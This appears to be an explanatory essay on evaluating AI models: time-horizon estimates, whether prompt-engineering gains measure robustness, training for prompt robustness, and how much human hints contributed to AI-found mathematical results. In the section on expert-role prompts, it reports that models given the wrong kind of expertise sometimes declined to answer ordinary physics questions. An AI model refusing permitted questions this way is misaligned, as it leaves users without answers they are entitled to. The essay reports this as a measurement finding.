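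The trend is more certain than any individual horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the normal differences between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Very long tasks are also scarce, which makes the latest estimates noisy. Cotra gives the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours.

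*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts a recent model's 50% horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes, on a set of tasks that the model had nearly mastered. The evaluators had previously expected models to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade. These tasks differ from METR's, so comparing the two horizons wouldn't measure exactly what written reasoning contributes. Still, a model that does more work per token needs fewer written steps, which leaves fewer places where its own text can mislead it.

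A 50% horizon is also a poor guide to when someone can leave an agent unsupervised. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with figures from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style figures from models' general benchmark scores, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's, so neither ratio is precise. But even a tenfold gap would be a reason for a company to measure success on its own work before relying on an agent for day-long tasks.

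## Does needing more prompt engineering mean a model is less robust?

A company trying two models on its own work might find that one does well with the first prompt, while the other needs a week of prompt rewriting to do as well. Many people would call the second model less robust. They reason that a robust model does equally well under any equivalent wording, so the first prompt should work as well as the best one, and a model whose score rises with tuning must lack robustness.

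The definitions of prompt gain and spread make part of this argument exact. Let *m(p₀)* be the score with the plain prompt, and suppose that the plain prompt and all the tuned ones belong to a single set of equivalent wordings. Then

$$\text{spread} = \underbrace{\max_i m(p_i) - m(p_0)}_{\text{prompt gain}} + \underbrace{m(p_0) - \min_i m(p_i)}_{\text{drop to the worst prompt}}$$

Neither part of the spread can be negative, so the prompt gain can't be larger than the whole spread. A model that gains 18 points just from rewording the prompt has a spread of at least 18 points, so the argument is correct that it isn't fully robust.

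Whether it is less robust than another model depends on the second part as well. Here are scores for two imaginary models.

| Model | Plain prompt | Best prompt | Worst prompt | Prompt gain | Drop to the worst prompt | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 91 | 60 | 1 | 30 | 31 |
| B | 70 | 88 | 68 | 18 | 2 | 20 |

Needing more prompt engineering doesn't mean a model is less robust. Model B benefits far more from prompt engineering than Model A, but A's scores vary more across prompt wordings. A model that needs little prompt engineering isn't necessarily robust either, since A needs almost none and still loses a third of its score under the worst wording.

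Even so, B is clearly the better choice only for someone who cares most about the worst case. A company that will use one fixed prompt gets 91 from A and 88 from B. If users write their own prompts and B averages 70, A would still do better on average unless more than two thirds of the prompts were as bad for A as its worst prompt.

Model A also had little room to improve. A model that scores 90% with the plain prompt can gain at most 10 points, whereas one that scores 70% can gain up to 30.

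### Gains that don't come from wording

The argument that a model is less robust if it needs more prompt engineering assumes that the tuned prompt asks for the same thing as the plain one, and often it doesn't. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang et al., 2026) illustrates prompt sensitivity with a model that replies "Bonjour Judy" to "Translate the sentence" and "Hi Judy" to "Translate to English". Only the second prompt names the target language, so a human translator given the first would have had to ask. The paper also recommends replacing "Check the inputs" with "Validate function parameters", partly because "Check the inputs" could refer either to data types or to whether the values make sense. In both cases the improvement comes from information that the plain prompt left out, so it is weak evidence about the model's robustness.

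A tuned prompt can add new information and make other changes at the same time. In Jo's car-wash test, the details about the user and the car added facts, but the reasoning instruction raised the score far more. That instruction suggested a way to approach the problem but added no facts, so missing facts can't explain most of the gain.

A small prompt gain can also mean that the model can't do the task at all. A model that guesses on a test with four options will score about 25% with any prompt, so its prompt gain and spread will both be about zero.

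A weak model can gain less from a better prompt than a strong one because it has trouble following the prompt. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) tested pretrained models that had not been instruction-tuned. They used Rouge-L, which measures how closely a reply matches the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised the average score of Qwen3 8B from 0.434 to 0.660, a gain of 0.226. The much weaker Llama 3.2 1B gained only 0.141, from 0.051 to 0.192, because it largely failed to follow the prompt's format. Instruction tuning raised its score to 0.479.

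Developers can also shrink the prompt gain by training a model on the wording that people usually try first. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of exam questions that end with "Answer with the letter of the correct option". An evaluator who uses that sentence as the plain prompt will find that tuning the prompt adds nothing, but a user who asks the same questions in an email may get much worse answers. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Sadrieh, cites 2024 work by Sun and colleagues in which instruction-tuned models consistently did worse on valid phrasings that hadn't appeared in training.

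### Why one prompt can't fix every question

Prompt engineers usually look for a single prompt that works across a whole set of questions. They may find no prompt that improves overall accuracy, even when individual answers depend heavily on the wording. Suppose a model answers questions 1 to 70 out of 100 correctly with one prompt, and questions 31 to 100 correctly with another. Its accuracy is 70% with either prompt, but switching prompts changes whether it gets 60 of the questions right.

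GPT-4o behaved somewhat like this in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), which tested it on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the graduate science test. The model answered each question 100 times with each prompt. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another began "I order you to answer the following question". Switching between these two changed accuracy on single questions by as much as 60 percentage points. The model did better on some questions with the polite prompt and on others with the order, and the differences balanced out over the whole test.

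The 60-point difference is an extreme case, taken from a list of the ten largest differences in each direction. It is still unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard error of a difference between two sets of 100 independent runs is at most about 7 points. But the model ran at temperature zero, where a slight shift in probability between two nearly tied answers can change the result of most runs. So a 60-point change in accuracy may reflect only a small change in the model's probabilities.

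Sadrieh's thesis measures how much of this variation a single prompt could remove. It compares the gap between the best and worst prompts over a whole dataset with the average gap on individual questions:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{gap over the dataset}}{\text{average gap per question}}$$

If one prompt were best on every question and another were worst on every question, the gap over the dataset would equal the average gap per question, and ρ would be zero. In the earlier table of four questions and four wordings, the gap over the dataset was 25 points. Two questions had a gap of 0 points and two had a gap of 100, so the average gap per question was 50 points and ρ is 50%.

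Averaged over 11 datasets and four small models, ρ was 54%. It was usually above 70% on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, but only about 15% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the likely ending of a passage. On HellaSwag, a few prompts did badly on nearly everything. ANLI had 15 prompts and HellaSwag five, which probably affects these figures because each extra prompt gives a question another chance to produce an odd result. But CB, another test with 15 prompts, averaged only about 34%, so the number of prompts can't explain all of the variation.

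Choosing the best prompt for a dataset can remove only the part of the variation that is common to all its questions. This would help a lot on HellaSwag, but on ANLI most of the variation would remain, and the small gain from choosing a better prompt would make the model look more robust than it is.

### Prompt search as hidden tuning

Finding the best prompt requires comparing scores on questions with known answers. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argued in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that researchers had overlooked this when they praised language models for learning tasks from a handful of examples. The prompts contained only a few examples, but the researchers had often used many more to choose the prompts. Perez and colleagues regard this as a form of tuning and argue that a fair comparison would be with a system trained on all the labeled examples, including the ones used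 to pick the prompt.

"True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" tested prompt selection when only five examples are available, both for choosing a prompt and for including in it. Nine versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 completed facts of 41 kinds, such as where a person was born, with about 12 prompts to choose from for each kind. One selection method hid each example in turn, put the other four in the prompt and recorded the probability that the model gave to the hidden answer. It then chose the prompt with the best total. A second method predicted each example from only the ones before it. Both methods averaged over all 120 possible orders of the five examples.

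The chosen prompts were barely more accurate than the average prompt, and 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best one. *Ask Me in a Different Way*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, gives accuracies for the largest GPT-3 of about 54% with the average prompt, 55% with the chosen one and 60% with the best. For most model sizes, the chosen prompt had only about a 56% chance of beating the average prompt. About 27% of the time, the chosen prompt lowered accuracy by around 13%.

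Smaller models often beat larger ones when only the smaller models' prompts are chosen using extra labeled data. A reader who saw only the final scores would draw the wrong conclusion about which model was better.

Some of the best prompt's lead is probably luck, because the researchers chose it using the same test scores that show its lead. They estimated accuracy on each kind of fact from 120 questions. If 12 prompts were all truly 54% accurate and their mistakes were independent, the highest of the 12 scores would average about 61%. The real effect of luck must be smaller, because prompts for the same fact tend to fail on the same questions, and the worst prompts were far worse than average. Still, someone who reused the best prompt on new questions should expect less than 60% accuracy.

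The models in this experiment are long out of date, but the same problem arises with any prompt gain, because the best score and the spread both tend to rise with the number of prompts tried. A team that spends a week tuning prompts for one model and an afternoon on another may well report a larger prompt gain for the first, even if the two are equally sensitive.

Even a perfectly robust model can appear to benefit from prompt engineering, because results vary between runs and one of the prompts tried will look best by chance. An engineer who doesn't account for this variation will credit the prompt for the difference.

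Tuning a prompt can also raise the score without making the result more stable. According to *Beyond Magic Words* (2026), automatic prompt search methods mostly aim for accuracy at one exact wording and seldom require close paraphrases to do equally well. Slightly rewording the winning prompt can then change performance a lot. A company that tunes a prompt this way and later edits a sentence could lose much of the gain.

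### Whether higher scores go with stability

If good results usually came with stable ones, a high score on the plain prompt would be some evidence of robustness after all. Xie and colleagues report a strong link between the two. They took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as writing code, fiction and calculations, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variations of each. Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 prompts, and Grok 4 Fast graded the answers from 1 to 100. For each instruction, the researchers compared the mean grade *y* over its 11 versions with the standard deviation *x*, and fitted the line

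$$y = 93.60 - 1.083\,x$$

with an *R*² of 0.70, which means that the standard deviation accounted for 70% of the variance in the mean. They call this a scaling law, a term that usually refers to how models improve with size or training. Here there was only one model answering the prompts. The result compares easy and hard instructions for Qwen-plus, so it can't show that better models are more robust.

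The link is also partly arithmetic, because the mean and standard deviation come from the same 11 grades. If an instruction earns 95 in every version, its mean is 95 and its standard deviation is 0. If two of the versions instead earn 35, the mean falls to about 84 and the standard deviation rises to about 23. Any damage to a few versions of a good prompt will both lower the mean and raise the variation.

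Some rewritten prompts were bound to worsen the results, because the five rewriting strategies included adding unrelated background, making the request vaguer with words like "roughly", and introducing typing errors. Qwen-plus may have answered a vaguer request exactly as asked and received a lower grade for it.

Xie and colleagues identify a group of prompts with low variation and low scores, which they label "consistent mediocrity". They also built an agent that rewrites prompts with technical terms and explicit instructions, such as changing "fix the code" to "debug the implementation based on syntax standards". On code generation, the agent reduced the variance in performance by 40.7%. This suggests that prompt engineering can make a system more stable, although the improvement is in the combination of model and prompt, not in the model alone. The rewritten prompts also ask for something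 more specific, so part of the reduction may come from clearer tasks.

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk et al., 2025) compares models by varying the formatting of few-shot prompts and measuring the spread on each task. The table shows averages over ten classification and multiple-choice tasks.

| Model | Accuracy | Spread, in points | Spread with majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
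| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5% | 19.0 | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 | not reported |

The two large models were much more robust than the two small ones, and Seleznyov and colleagues conclude that scale improves robustness. Within each pair, though, the more accurate model had the larger spread. GPT-4.1 was only two points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but its spread was about a sixth as large. Four models and ten tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but enough to show that accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring robustness directly.

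The last column shows the effect of asking the question in several formats and taking the most common answer. This reduced the spread in 19 of 20 cases and left accuracy almost unchanged. It requires no search for the best prompt, but each answer takes several queries. Without voting, even the large models had spreads of 8 to 10 points on some tasks.

### Training models to handle many wordings

Developers can try to remove prompt sensitivity by training a model on several wordings of each task. Sadrieh and Štefánik compared ways of doing this on four Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, which contained types of task that were not in the training data.

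Training on many wordings helped the two smallest models most with their worst prompts. Compared with training on a single wording, varying the wording between batches but not within them raised Llama 3.2 1B's worst-prompt score from 0.210 to 0.363 and Qwen3 0.6B's from 0.308 to 0.449. But the gap between the best and worst prompts was still 40–57% of performance across the methods. Several of the methods slightly but significantly lowered Llama 3.1 8B's worst-prompt score.

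A smaller spread in scores across prompts isn't always an improvement. One method put every wording of an example into the same training batch, which narrowed the spread mainly by lowering the score with the best prompt. A company that chose its model by spread alone might pick this version and get worse results than it could have.

Sadrieh and Štefánik trace the problem to conflicting updates. Training adjusts each parameter up or down after every batch. For 57–64% of the parameters, at least two wordings of the same examples produced updates in opposite directions, which partly canceled when the wordings were combined in one batch. The conflict was strongest in the model's early layers, which depend most on the exact wording.

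Two more elaborate methods, PPCL and CoIN, added a penalty for treating equivalent prompts differently. PPCL penalizes differences in the probabilities of the answer. CoIN brings the hidden states of equivalent prompts closer together and pushes apart those of prompts that look alike but have different meanings. Both methods were mostly no better than ordinary training on varied wordings.

CoIN failed because the model learned the distinction over the correct answer, which a user's prompt doesn't include. When the researchers measured the hidden states over the correct answer, where the penalty had applied during training, CoIN's separation score was 0.74–0.79, against at most 0.063 for the other methods. At the end of the prompt, before any answer, its advantage shrank to at most 0.03, and in the Llama models it did worse than the best of the simpler methods.

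PPCL's benefits were also mostly limited to the kinds of task in its training data. Seleznyov and colleagues had earlier found that training with a similar penalty gave a larger spread and lower accuracy than training on varied formats alone. They also found that light training on varied formats did little for robustness.

Sadrieh tries to resolve the conflicts directly in a thesis that uses the same models and datasets as the paper with Štefánik. For each parameter, a method called Prompt-TIES finds the direction of change that most wordings produce and ignores changes in the other direction. On the two small models, this and a related method nearly halved the variation between wordings of the same question, but they lowered accuracy somewhat on Llama 3.2 1B. They had no such advantage on the two larger models, where training adjusted only a small set of added parameters.

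Sadrieh also read the answers to six questions that the model had answered especially inconsistently after ordinary multi-wording training. With Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under every wording on four of them. One of those four answers was wrong, so on that question the training had made the model more consistent but no more accurate.

These experiments cover small models and tasks with short answers, and larger developers may have better methods. They do show that someone can raise a model's worst score without changing its best, or narrow the spread by lowering the best score. The prompt gain alone would not distinguish between these two cases.

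### Claims that prompt engineering is in decline

Some developers now play down the importance of prompts. In July 2026, *Head Of Anthropic's Claude Code Says Prompt Engineering Not That Important* (Montti, 2026) reported this view from Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, and *All'Intelligenza Artificiale serve un capo, non un istruttore* (Ticinonline, 2026) reported that OpenAI had rewritten its guidance because fewer instructions produce better results.

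Both companies benefit if customers believe their models are easy to use. They may also be right, but OpenAI's advice doesn't imply that its models are now insensitive to prompts. If removing instructions improves the results, the results still depend on the prompt. This effect can be large, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on the car-wash question inside long product prompts show.

Independent tests support the narrower claim that giving a model an expert role, a popular technique, no longer helps much with factual questions. In *Playing Pretend*, the fourth of the Wharton reports, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tried prompts such as "You are a world-class physics expert" on six models. The questions included nearly 200 at PhD level and 300 others of similar difficulty (Knowledge at Wharton, *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*). The expert roles gave no consistent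 improvement, even when the expertise matched the subject. Meincke, who worked on the report, said that people had expected such roles to help when language models first came out, "but it matters less today".

The wrong role could still do harm. Telling models to answer as a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six, though this isn't an equivalent prompt, since a toddler shouldn't know graduate physics. More troublingly, models given the wrong kind of expertise sometimes declined to answer, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts. A tester who tried only sensible expert roles would have found almost no gain from prompting and missed these refusals.

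OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have often encouraged users to assign roles to models, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Developers' advice for or against a prompting technique is therefore a weak substitute for measurements. Users may need less prompting skill than they once did, but Brittlebench found that rewording prompts still lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

Some of the prompt engineering may also have moved into the system prompts of commercial products, where users don't see it. If developers improve these system prompts, users will need to tune their own prompts less, even though the model hasn't changed. To learn whether the model itself needs less prompt engineering, an evaluator has to test it without the product's system prompt and harness, or keep both the same in every comparison.

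### When prompt gain is evidence about robustness

A large gain from prompt tuning is good evidence of sensitivity if the tuned prompt differs from the plain one only in wording. If the tuned prompt also contains a fact, a definition or a required format that the plain prompt lacks, the evaluator should add it to the plain prompt and measure the gain again. If the gain disappears, it came from the missing information. In the translation example, "Translate the sentence into English" is the fair baseline.

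The scoring method also has to stay the same, because changing it can change the result. Seleznyov and colleagues found that models were always more sensitive to format when they wrote out an answer than when the program picked the most probable of the permitted options. Sadrieh argues that picking the most probable option can hide sensitivity, because the right option only has to be slightly more probable than the others, whatever the model would have written. Hua and colleagues, however, found that models looked far more sensitive when scored by option probabilities than when scored by their written answers. An evaluator should therefore score the replies that users would see, using a method that accepts any correct form of the answer.

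To compare model A with model B, the evaluator could write 20 equivalent prompts, including the plain one, and try all of them on both models. Otherwise, one model could show a larger gain just because the evaluator tried more prompts on it. If the evaluator also tunes a prompt for each model separately, both models should get the same number of attempts. The temperature, amount of reasoning and tools should be the same throughout.

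The evaluator should then split the questions in half, use the first half to find each model's best and worst prompts, and run those prompts and the plain one several times on the second half. Suppose B's best prompt scores 88 on the first half and 82 on the second, while the plain prompt scores 70 on both. The evaluator should report a prompt gain of 12 points. The other 6 points of the first-half gain came from luck or from features of those questions that didn't carry over to the second half.

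If the 12 points are well outside the run-to-run variation, equivalent wordings can change B's score by at least that much. A's 1-point gain gives almost no information about its robustness, and the evaluator has to look at the worst prompt to find the 30-point drop. Comparing the answers to each question is also useful, because two prompts with the same score can get different questions right.

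## What counts as a hint, and what a result without hints shows

Adding the target language to a translation prompt only completes the task description. Naming the theorem a proof depends on is a hint, because it narrows the search for the answer. A hint weakens the claim that the model found the answer itself, and how much it does so depends on what the hint rules out.

Suppose a model is equally likely to try any of 16 approaches to an unsolved conjecture. Eight aim at a proof and eight at a counterexample, and only one of the proofs works. Telling the model that the conjecture is true leaves eight approaches and doubles its chance of picking the right one. Naming the right approach leaves one, and listing all 16 rules out nothing. If a hint reduces *N* equally likely approaches to *M*, its size in bits is

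$$\log_2 \frac{N}{M}$$

which is 1 bit for the news that the conjecture is true, 4 bits for the right approach and 0 for the full list. Nobody can count the approaches to a real problem, so the formula is only a way of thinking about hints. It does explain how a long prompt can contain almost no hint while a single word contains a large one.

| What people supply | What it rules out | What the model still did itself |
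|---|---|---|
| The answer's format | Answers of the wrong form | Nearly everything, unless the format gives away the structure of the solution |
| A demand for effort | Stopping early | All of the solution, but not the decision to persist |
| News that a solution exists | Looking in the opposite direction, or giving up | The method and the answer |
| A suggested method | Other methods | Making the method work |
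| A partial answer | Everything that conflicts with that part | The remaining steps |
| Feedback between attempts | Answers like the ones that failed | The final answer, but not noticing the earlier mistakes |
| A choice of which output to keep | The wrong outputs | Producing a right answer at least once, but not recognizing it |

The order is rough and the kinds overlap. Even a required format can give information. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* introduces a benchmark of unsolved problems, one of which is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular kind of symmetry. Epoch AI looked for problems that the contributing mathematician thought at least 80% likely to be solvable as stated. A model with this information can infer that the polynomial probably exists.

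Users often combine demands for effort with feedback. *You Should Do a Breakthrough* reprints the four messages Dmitry Rybin, a recent PhD graduate, sent to GPT-5.6 Pro to disprove the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture. The conjecture, which concerns flows in networks, had been open for about 30 years. Rybin first asked for a "structured counterexample" to the general, non-planar case and told the model to "do a breakthrough". In the other three messages, he told it to continue, to develop a clear strategy from a deeper understanding of the problem, and to stop settling for partial results.

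*Brute intelligence* compares this to a five-year-old who keeps asking "why?" Rybin suggested no construction, but asking for a counterexample ruled out every attempt to prove the conjecture. An equally enthusiastic request for a proof would have sent the model the wrong way. Feedback can also go beyond encouragement. OpenAI described its supervision on First Proof, a set of ten research problems released in February 2026, as limited, but it sometimes suggested strategies for the model to retry, which is partly a hint about the method.

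### News and partial answers

Two related results from July 2026 show the difference between knowing that an answer exists and having part of it. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, states that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. The determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. On July 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that Claude Fable 5 had found a counterexample in three dimensions.

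The Gaussian Moments Conjecture concerns polynomials in independent random variables that follow the standard bell curve. According to the conjecture, if *P* is such a polynomial and the average of *P^m* is zero for every *m* ≥ 1, then for any polynomial *Q* the average of *QP^m* is zero once *m* is large enough. Mathematicians had already proved that if this held for every number of variables, the Jacobian conjecture would be true. Alpöge's announcement therefore meant that the Gaussian Moments Conjecture had to fail for some number of variables.

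Long (2026), in *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture*, describes what happened next. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro received the news that the Jacobian conjecture was false, with the question of whether a small counterexample to the Gaussian conjecture might therefore exist. It produced one in four variables with no further human input. Claude Fable 5 then saw that example and found another in three variables. In both, for any polynomial *A* in one variable,

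$$\mathbb{E}\big(A(Z)\,P^m\big) = m!\,\times\,\text{the coefficient of } z^m \text{ in } A(z)(1+z)^{m-1}$$

where *Z* is a combination of the random variables. If *A* is 1, the polynomial on the right has degree *m* − 1, so the coefficient of *z^m* is zero and so is the average of *P^m*. If *A* is *z*, the coefficient is 1 and the average is *m*!, which is never zero. Taking *Q* = *Z* therefore breaks the conjecture for every *m*.

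ChatGPT had hints about which way the answer went and that a small example was worth looking for, but it had no part of the construction. Long followed the known chain of reasoning from Alpöge's map and found that it guarantees a failure in 158 variables but doesn't produce the polynomials. Neither small example uses any feature of that map. Claude had a much larger hint, a complete working example. It still had to find a way to replace two of the variables with one, but its result is weaker evidence that a model can find such a counterexample from scratch.

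Selecting an output can be an even larger hint. If a model solves a problem in only one of 100 runs, a mathematician who reads all 100 answers and publishes the right one has supplied 6.6 bits of information, compared with 4 bits for naming the right approach out of 16. If a checking program selects the answer instead, no person has narrowed the search, and the credit belongs to the model and the checker together.

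### The cycle double cover prompt

A graph is a set of points joined by lines, called edges. A cycle double cover is a collection of loops that together use every edge exactly twice. In the 1970s and 1980s, several mathematicians conjectured that every graph without a bridge has one. A bridge is an edge whose removal would split a connected part of the graph in two. In July 2026, OpenAI released a proof by GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and published the full prompt as *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”*.

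| Instruction | Kind | Mathematical guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of a graph, bridge, cycle and cover | The task itself | Only what the question needs |
| Special cases, reductions to other unproved conjectures and computer checks up to a fixed size don't count | Format | None about how to prove it |
| Assume that a complete proof exists | News | Rules out looking for a counterexample |
| Use up to 64 agents at once | Effort and harness | None |
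| Begin with varied approaches, from a list of eleven items that includes "flow formulations" | Suggested methods | Some, but very broad |
| Keep agents independent, group them by idea, and leave blocked routes unless someone has a new mechanism | Managing the search | General research advice |
| Check every candidate proof for seven named errors | Feedback, arranged in advance | Specific to this problem |
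| Return only with a complete proof, and work for at least eight hours before considering giving up | Effort | None |
| Search the web only for background and standard theorems, and don't answer that the conjecture is open | Restriction and effort | None |

The prompt contained mathematical guidance, namely the assumption that the conjecture is true and the lists of approaches and errors. To judge how much this helped, we need to compare it with the argument in OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*.

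The proof first uses a standard result to restrict the problem to graphs in which three edges meet at every vertex. It then uses a theorem from the 1970s to give each edge a label of three bits, not all zero, so that the labels at each vertex add up to zero (counting 1 + 1 as 0 in each position). The new step replaces each label with a pair of three-bit strings whose difference is that label. At every vertex, each string must appear in none or two of the three pairs.

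Such pairs give the cover. For any string, the edges whose pairs contain it form separate loops, because each vertex touches none or two of those edges. Every edge has two strings in its pair, so it belongs to exactly two of these sets of loops.

It is easy to choose suitable pairs at a single vertex, but both ends of an edge must give it the same pair. This requirement produces a system of linear equations. To show that these always have a solution, the proof reduces a possible obstruction to a sum that counts certain edges once from each end. Each of these edges contributes 1 + 1 = 0, so the sum is zero and there is no obstruction.

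The labels in the first step are a flow, so "flow formulations" pointed towards the successful approach. But it was seventh in a list of eleven items that also included reductions, embeddings and extremal arguments, and the agents were instructed to explore widely. Flows were also an obvious place to look, since François Jaeger, one of the two people who independently proved the theorem about labels, had written a survey of the conjecture. The prompt didn't include the idea of replacing labels with pairs or a way to make the pairs match.

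The list of errors was more specialized. It included warnings about closed paths that repeat an edge and so aren't cycles, reductions that create a bridge, and arguments that assume an equivalent form of the conjecture. These warnings could have helped the agents reject bad proofs, but they don't lead to a good one. OpenAI was guessing when it told the agents to assume that a proof exists, because the problem was still open. If the conjecture had been false, that instruction would have kept 64 agents working on an impossible task.

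In Howlett's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (2026), MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says that most of the prompt was "scaffolding" to make the model put in the necessary effort. That seems right, although we can't tell which parts of the scaffolding mattered. The prompt set an eight-hour minimum, but the model finished in just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. The model therefore didn't follow the instruction literally, unless the agents' hours count separately. The instruction may have discouraged the agents from giving up, or it may have done nothing. Finding out would require repeated runs without it.

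OpenAI attributes the proof entirely to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which is fair for the central mathematical idea. But the model worked in a 64-agent harness, with an assumed direction and an expert's list of likely mistakes. A user who pasted only the conjecture into a chat window might not have got the proof. OpenAI also published only the prompt that worked, so readers can't tell from this result how often similar prompts fail.

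### An expert's conversation and a solution without one

Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, used ChatGPT to study the Jacobian counterexample after Claude had found it. Tao's conversation was full of hints, but they concern the explanation of why the counterexample works and have no bearing on how Claude found it.

The map needed explaining. Tao (2026) points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that a map of this degree could have a Jacobian determinant of degree 18, and about 1,300 coefficients have to vanish to make it constant. Three general polynomials of degree seven in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. Tao's explanation starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, any of which could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different starting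 points lead to the same result and the map can't be reversed.

Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs reward expertise*, notes that Tao made several of the mathematical leaps and almost never took ChatGPT's advice about where to go next. When an answer seemed wrong, Tao would write something like "this looks more complex than I was hoping for". In one message quoted in *Brute intelligence*, he asked whether there was a general theory of "twisted jacobians", and in another he said he expected a particular linear algebra operation to appear. Through these messages, Tao suggested methods, gave feedback and chose which ideas to pursue. Goedecke doubts that a non-expert could reach the same point even with unlimited use of the model, so the conversation is good evidence of what Tao and ChatGPT can do together, but not of what ChatGPT can do alone.

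It is harder to say what hints Claude had when it found the counterexample. Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician quoted in The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, cautioned that it had taken more than a one-line prompt. Nearly two months later, van den Essen wrote in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that it was still unclear how Alpöge had found the example, apart from the use of AI. Van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, then showed how to find one with elementary mathematics. Because a counterexample was already known by then, this reconstruction can't show that the original search was easy.

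Aaron Lou, an OpenAI researcher, reported that an internal model had found essentially the same counterexample on its own. This would strongly support independent discovery if the run came before Alpöge's announcement. A later run might have benefited from the news that the conjecture was false.

The first solution to an open problem in Epoch AI's benchmark is a cleaner test of whether human prompting was necessary. A hypergraph is a set of points together with groups of those points, which can be of any size. The goal in Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* is to construct hypergraphs with as many points as possible. Each point must be in at least one group, and for any selection of groups, at most *n* points may belong to exactly one selected group. Mathematicians already had a formula for building such hypergraphs. For *n* = 15 it gives 43 points, so a solution needed at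 least 44, and it also had to beat the formula by a constant factor for larger *n*.

Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got the first solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Barreto was studying mathematics at Cambridge, and Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes Price as a 23-year-old with no advanced training in the subject. They were less likely than Tao to supply expert guidance, but they could still have given a useful hint. Will Brian, the mathematician who contributed the problem, confirmed the solution. He had previously wondered whether its approach might work.

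Epoch AI then ran other models four times each in its general harness. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the problem once, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting solved it twice each. The published prompt gives the definitions, the existing formula, the goal and the required answer format, a Python program. The formula draws attention to the construction that needs improving, but a model can't beat a bound without knowing what it is. The models therefore didn't need guidance from Barreto and Price, whatever the pair contributed to the first solution.

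Three older models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking) failed all 12 of their combined runs. If all 24 runs had been equally likely to succeed, the chance of all five successes coming from the newer models would be only about 2%. The results for a single model are much less certain, because a model that succeeds half the time would still have a 1 in 16 chance of failing four runs in a row. Epoch AI also didn't check whether the models that succeeded in its harness could prove that their constructions work for every *n*.

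In July 2026, Epoch AI removed the problem from the benchmark because it wasn't notable enough, not because of how a model had solved it. The problem's limited notability affects how much the solution matters to mathematics, but not the comparison between runs with and without human steering.

### Autonomy levels and interaction cards

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, propose a standard way to report such differences. Their Google DeepMind system, Aletheia, uses Gemini to generate a solution, check it in ordinary language and revise it, until the checker accepts it or the attempts run out. They classify results by the importance of the mathematics, from 0 for negligible novelty to 4 for a landmark breakthrough, and separately by who did the essential work:

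- Level H is primarily human, with minor help from AI such as literature searches or routine proofs.
- Level C is a collaboration in which both people and AI contribute something essential.
- Level A is essentially autonomous, with no essential human intervention in the core mathematics.

Feng and colleagues also propose human-AI interaction cards, which list the main exchanges in order. In the card for a paper on quantities called eigenweights, a person asks for the calculation in three families of cases, one after another, and Aletheia solves all three. Feng and colleagues rate the paper A2, meaning autonomous and publishable. In the card for a paper on independent sets in graphs, Aletheia gives the human authors a hint about the method by supplying an outline with the crucial ideas. The humans worked out the details and devised simpler proofs, so the paper is rated C2.

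The cards are more informative than the usual brief disclosure. Tao's post, for example, ends with a statement that an AI chatbot discussed various aspects of the problem and confirmed several calculations. A card would show whether Tao or ChatGPT first made each suggestion. Feng and colleagues also link to the raw prompts and outputs, so readers can check their summaries.

The levels are harder to apply than they look. Feng and colleagues place two papers at Level H partly because the human authors could have supplied the AI's contributions themselves. But in one of them, Aletheia found a better bound than any person or other system had, so the authors could hardly have been expected to supply it. The test also depends on the authors' expertise, since a model's contribution might be minor to an expert but essential to a student.

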